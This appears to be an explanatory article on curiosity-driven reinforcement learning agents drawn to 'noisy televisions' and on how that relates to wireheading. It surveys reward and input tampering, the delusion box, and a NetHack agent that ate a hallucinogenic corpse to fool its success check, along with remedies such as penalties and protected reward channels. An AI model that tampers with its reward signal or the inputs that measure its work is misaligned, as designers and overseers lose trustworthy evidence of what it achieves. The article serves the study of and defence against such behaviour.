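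Viteri and colleagues also tried simplified versions in 22 small sets of worlds, each with four or eight possibilities. The agents planned three steps ahead and were tested on how well their records could reproduce four-step experiments. One version had a lower worst-case error than the Brier reward in 18 of the 22 sets, tied in two and lost in two. But the researchers designed the presentation and controls after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark with criteria set in advance produced no wins over the Brier reward. They do not claim that their score is better in general.

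The proofs are recent. Viteri and colleagues report that AI assistants contributed to them and generated the formal versions in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But the main result about surprise is easy to check by hand, since this only requires comparing the rewards of the two modes at each step.

These results describe the best policy in a small constructed world, not what a neural network would learn to do. A trained agent has no exact list of possible worlds, and practical methods such as VIME, which rewards information gain about a network's weights, have to approximate the agent's beliefs. An agent with approximate beliefs might get stuck on noise that KL-KSA would ignore.

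An agent that learns by trial and error may try inspection several times before it settles on the display. Its training data then contain answers about the alarm that it would never have collected by following its final policy from the start.

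## How far this resembles wireheading

An ideal agent rewarded for surprise will watch random colours forever and pass up something it could learn. This closely resembles wireheading, where an agent gets reward by acting on the process that produces the reward signal instead of doing what the designer wanted to encourage. Whether it counts as wireheading depends on the definition, and on whether the random pictures appear on a television in the maze or over the agent's own camera.

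### What counts as wireheading

The idea of wireheading goes back to 1954, when Olds and Milner published experiments on rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), the rats quickly got addicted to pressing a button that stimulated this area, and even forgot to eat and sleep.

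AISafety.info's *What is wireheading?* defines the term broadly, as direct stimulation of an agent's reward mechanism without the agent achieving its goals in the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes agents that take a shortcut to the reward sensor. The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* notes that people use the word for a few subtly different things.

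Everitt and colleagues prefer the term reward tampering and divide it into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, the feedback that trains that program, or the program's output, in a way that breaks the designer's assumptions. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program alone but changes how its input relates to the parts of the world that matter for the task. A robot can acceptably change what its camera shows by turning its head, but putting a picture in front of the camera is tampering. In their example, an agent rewarded for moving diamonds to a goal area can instead tape little pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

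In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong says an agent wireheads if it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that then fails to measure the goal. His example is an AI rewarded for raising air pressure. It would be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter, threatened the people who set the reward, or built a small dome around each barometer and pumped in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be bad, but not clearly wireheading. Armstrong admits the boundary is not sharp, because the domes could grow until one covered the planet.

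*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the measurement. Reward hacking more generally can occur even when the reward correctly measures what the designer built it to measure, because that quantity is a poor substitute for the real objective. Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude "gaming" a reward function from reward tampering, although they also describe input tampering as one variety of gaming.

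### A lever and a remote control

Like the rats, a curious agent can get a reward just by pressing a button. That reward normally comes from things like food for the rats, and from unfamiliar places for the agent.

The agent can also abandon the task entirely. If the novelty bonus is large enough, even an agent that knows where the goal is earns more reward by pressing the remote.

Better optimization can make the problem worse, because an agent that has learned to maximize surprise may do little but press the remote's button. Even perfect prediction and planning didn't help the ideal agents in the alarm environment.

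The case against the comparison is that the television is an ordinary object in the maze. Pressing the remote changes the picture, and the agent's camera shows the new picture accurately. The program that computes the bonus runs unaltered, and the agent gets the bonus the designer specified for a real prediction error. The fault lies in the designer's choice of prediction error as a proxy for how much the agent still has to learn. For a television on a wall, this is better described as reward hacking without interfering with the measurement than as wireheading.

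Curiosity makes reward tampering harder to distinguish from ordinary exploration in one respect. The bonus comes from a model that keeps learning, so every step changes the agent's reward function. If any influence on the reward function counted as tampering, ordinary exploration would count too. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by asking whether the agent broke the conditions that the designer relied on, and the designer of a curious agent relies on the model learning from experience. But they leave goals that arise from intrinsic objectives to future work, so their analysis doesn't settle such cases.

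### Four test cases

The table applies these definitions to four things a curious agent might do.

| Action | Reward function tampering | Input tampering | Manipulating a narrow channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the remote of a TV on a wall | No | No | Arguable |
| Firing at a wall | No | No | Probably not |
| Covering the camera with random pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Editing the stored bonus | Yes | No | Yes |

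Whether using the remote counts as wireheading is arguable under Armstrong's definition, because it depends on how varied the agent's world is. He discusses *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled and hit the same targets instead of finishing the course. He thinks this is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is much of what the game is about. He would find the label more natural if an agent could get a high score by going in circles in the city-building game *SimCity*, because that score should reflect many different activities. By this reasoning, watching one small screen looks more like wireheading in a large building than in a single room.

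Firing at a wall resembles wireheading the least. The shot has a real effect in the game, and the effect follows rules that a better model could learn. The curiosity bonus therefore reflects something the agent doesn't know, even if knowing it wouldn't help in the maze.

Random pixels over the camera are different because they hide the maze. The bonus should depend on how unfamiliar the agent's surroundings are, but once noise fills the view, the surroundings no longer affect the bonus. This is the same problem as putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera.

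Editing the stored bonus is wireheading under every definition here. It also makes curiosity irrelevant, because an agent that can write any number into its reward counter can raise its reward without a television or a prediction error.

Several "noisy television" experiments fall between the first case and the third. Burda and colleagues put the television in the maze, while Savinov and colleagues put it over part of the agent's display. Jarrett and colleagues, like Mavor-Parker and colleagues, let the agent fill its whole view with noise or photographs. These last two experiments are close to input tampering, although one could object that the researchers deliberately supplied the action, so its effects were within the range they intended.

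A trained agent in the dungeon game *NetHack* found a similar trick that nobody had built in. D'Oro, in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, describes an agent whose task was to stand next to a character called the oracle. The success check only tested whether the oracle's symbol was beside the agent's. The agent killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate its hallucinogenic corpse, which made nearby monsters appear as random characters. It then stayed near a monster until the monster happened to look like the oracle.

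Agents trained this way completed the task 30% of the time. A co-lead author on the underlying research explained in a comment that pressing "Enter" changed the hallucinated characters without any game time passing, so the monster couldn't attack. The key in effect worked as a remote control for what the agent saw.

D'Oro calls this wireheading, and it fits the definition of input tampering well. But the agent's incentives differed from a curious agent's. It needed one particular random picture to satisfy the task's success check, and its intrinsic reward came from a language model's judgements of game messages. An agent with a surprise bonus could have collected reward from every hallucination.

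### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask what ideal agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations. They place a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At each step the agent sends the box a small program, which turns the real observation into the one the agent receives. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged.

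The reward-seeking agent reads its reward from its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of $\bar{r}$ without the box, Ring and Orseau's argument shows that it will use the box at the latest when its probability that there is one exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}$$

For an average reward of 0.5, this is about 67%.

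The goal-seeking agent gets its reward when its observations show that it has reached a goal, so it has the box produce those observations. This usually takes fewer steps than reaching the goal. The prediction-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, so it has the box show something predictable. Both agents stop observing the world and see only what they have the box show.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. The delusion box can't help it for long, because the agent wrote the box's program and learns nothing about the world from its output. Ring and Orseau conclude that this is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designer intended. They also briefly consider a surprise-seeking agent, which gets a reward of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction, and argue that it can't use the box to maximize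 its reward either.

That last result seems to contradict everything about the noisy television, but it depends on an assumption. Their worlds and the programs in the box are deterministic, so an ideal agent can work out what its own program will display. Suppose we give the box a source of true randomness:

| Agent | Deterministic box | Box with random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Shows the maximum reward | No change |
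| Goal-seeking | Fakes the goal | No change |
| Prediction-seeking | Shows something predictable | No change |
| Surprise-seeking | Can't use it to maximize reward | Shows noise |
| Knowledge-seeking, 2011 version | Doesn't use it consistently | Shows noise |
| Information-seeking, 2013 version | Doesn't use it consistently | Still has no lasting use for it |

The right-hand column goes beyond Ring and Orseau's paper, but it follows from what each agent maximizes. If the box shows one of 16 random channels, the surprise-seeking agent is wrong 15 times in 16 and averages a reward of 0.94 per step. If the box shows 200 random black-or-white pixels, the agent is wrong almost every time and gets close to the maximum reward.

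A surprisal bonus gives the agent even less reason to leave the box. A view of 200 black-or-white pixels has at most 200 bits of entropy, and random noise reaches that limit at every step, so no real room can give a higher bonus on average, however new it is. In the nine-room example the best plan was to explore first, but with this box the best plan can be to watch noise from the start and never explore.

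The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent seeks entropy, so it also shows itself noise. The 2013 agent learns nothing from a box whose odds it already knows, and it loses real information if it covers its view.

A trained agent wouldn't need true randomness, since a deterministic number generator in the box would be enough to defeat its model.

Everitt and colleagues call the delusion box problem "input tampering". They note that an agent has less reason to corrupt its observations if it also needs them to navigate. This gives little protection to an agent trained on surprise alone, because once noise provides the maximum bonus wherever it stands, the agent no longer needs to see where it is going.

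### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) directly compares the remote-controlled television with tampering. Its agents have three numerical "needs", which fall when the agent sees something new, picks up an object or opens a door. Each need starts at 0.5 and slowly rises again after a fall. The agent's drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 0.75. The intrinsic reward at each step is the fall in this drive. In some runs the agent also has an action that sets all three needs to zero.

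Metoyer writes that the reset action and the television both give the agent intrinsic reward that it controls and that doesn't help with the task. But Metoyer distinguishes wireheading from "farming", such as dropping a key and picking it up again to relieve a need. Farming happens in the world, while the reset action changes the numbers that the reward function takes as input. By that distinction, a television on a wall belongs with farming, even though Metoyer compares it with the reset.

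In a small grid world, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It solved this task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, adding the reset action reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

But the reason differs from the one for the television. Each reward is a fall in the drive, so the rewards over an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, which can't exceed 0.75, while a prediction-error bonus has no such cap. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that the best known routes reset the needs once or twice and still reach the goal, for a total discounted reward of at least 1.46, so giving up on the task was a poor way to maximize reward.

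The agents had failed to learn this. Their choices were close to random at the end of training, and in the runs where needs rose slowly they typically pressed reset on only 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from choosing evenly among seven actions. A better optimizer would have solved the task, whereas with the television it may press the button more often. That tendency to get worse with better optimization makes the television look like wireheading, but it is missing from this example, which fits the definition of tampering more closely.

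### Procrastination and gambling

Savinov and Lillicrap compare watching the television to procrastination and write of "instant gratification". The comparison fits in that a small reward within reach can displace a larger one farther away. But procrastinating means putting off a task one knows about, and an agent in the maze may never have found the goal. Impatience is not necessarily the problem either, since the ideal surprise-seeking agents of Viteri and colleagues chose the random display however heavily they weighted distant rewards.

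OpenAI compared the agent to a gambler at a slot machine, which explains why the button stays unpredictable after thousands of presses. The comparison also fits how surprisal works when the odds are uneven. If a television shows one channel nine times in ten and another the rest of the time, the common channel gives 0.15 bits and the rare one 3.32, a bit like a small jackpot. But a gambler wants particular outcomes and usually loses money over time, whereas an agent with 16 equally likely channels gets the same 4 bits from every press.

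Randomness can distract people too, and *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a university lecture by Modirshanechi (2023), covers this alongside the noisy television. But similar behavior in people and agents can have different causes, and this is also true of addiction. Armstrong writes in a comment that he has done minor addictive things, such as reading the news, while knowing before, during and after that he didn't want to. A curious agent presses the button because its training reinforced doing so, and it need not have any such conflict.

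### Which remedy fits which problem

If the problem is a misspecified bonus, the remedy is a different bonus, such as one for information gain or learning progress. A better bonus should also reduce or remove the agent's incentive to cover the camera with noise, which is one kind of tampering, but it doesn't protect the camera.

Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its experience can create a new loophole. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes this problem, credits it to Rayhawk, and shows that pseudorandomness makes it easy to construct. Suppose an agent builds a device that prints 1,000 random-looking bits generated from a secret 32-bit number, then reveals the number. If the agent already knows how the device works, its description of the output shrinks from about 1,000 bits to about 32. It can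 repeat this with a new secret as often as it likes, earning reward each time while learning nothing else about the world.

Another option is to penalize the action. Metoyer subtracted 0.1 from the task reward for each reset, and all 20 runs solved the grid world, compared with 3 of 20 with a penalty of 0.01 and 1 of 20 with no penalty. For the 16-channel television with a bonus weight of 0.01, each press adds 0.04, so a penalty above 0.04 would make pressing a net loss. But the designer has to know which action to penalize. When Savinov and colleagues removed their agent's gun, it seems to have turned to textured walls instead.

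If an agent can edit its stored bonus, no formula for the bonus will help, because the agent can overwrite the result. The designer has to protect the reward channel or remove the incentive to tamper with it. Everitt and colleagues mention isolating or encrypting the reward process, but don't expect this to work against increasingly capable agents. They favour designs such as current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent judges its future by the reward function it has now. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting that function unless the outcome scores well under the current one.

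These protections do little to keep the agent from the television. If the bonus is encrypted, the agent can still use the remote. In the nine-room example, suppose the agent judges every plan by its current model and so assumes that the bonuses never shrink. It then expects 10 bits from every visit to a new room and 4 from every press of the button. It visits each room until the bonus there drops below 4, which takes two visits, and presses the button from then on, as the best plan did without the protection.

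For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world or on its whole history of actions and observations. An agent that knows it has taped a picture of a diamond to its lens would then get no reward for doing so. A belief-based reward again fails with the television, because the agent correctly believes that channel 7 has come up and could not have predicted that belief either. A history-based reward can work if it counts presses made in one place, since that count keeps rising whatever the screen shows.

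Belief-based rewards also need a good model of the world. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The requirement is awkward for a curious agent, which gets its bonus because its model is still poor.
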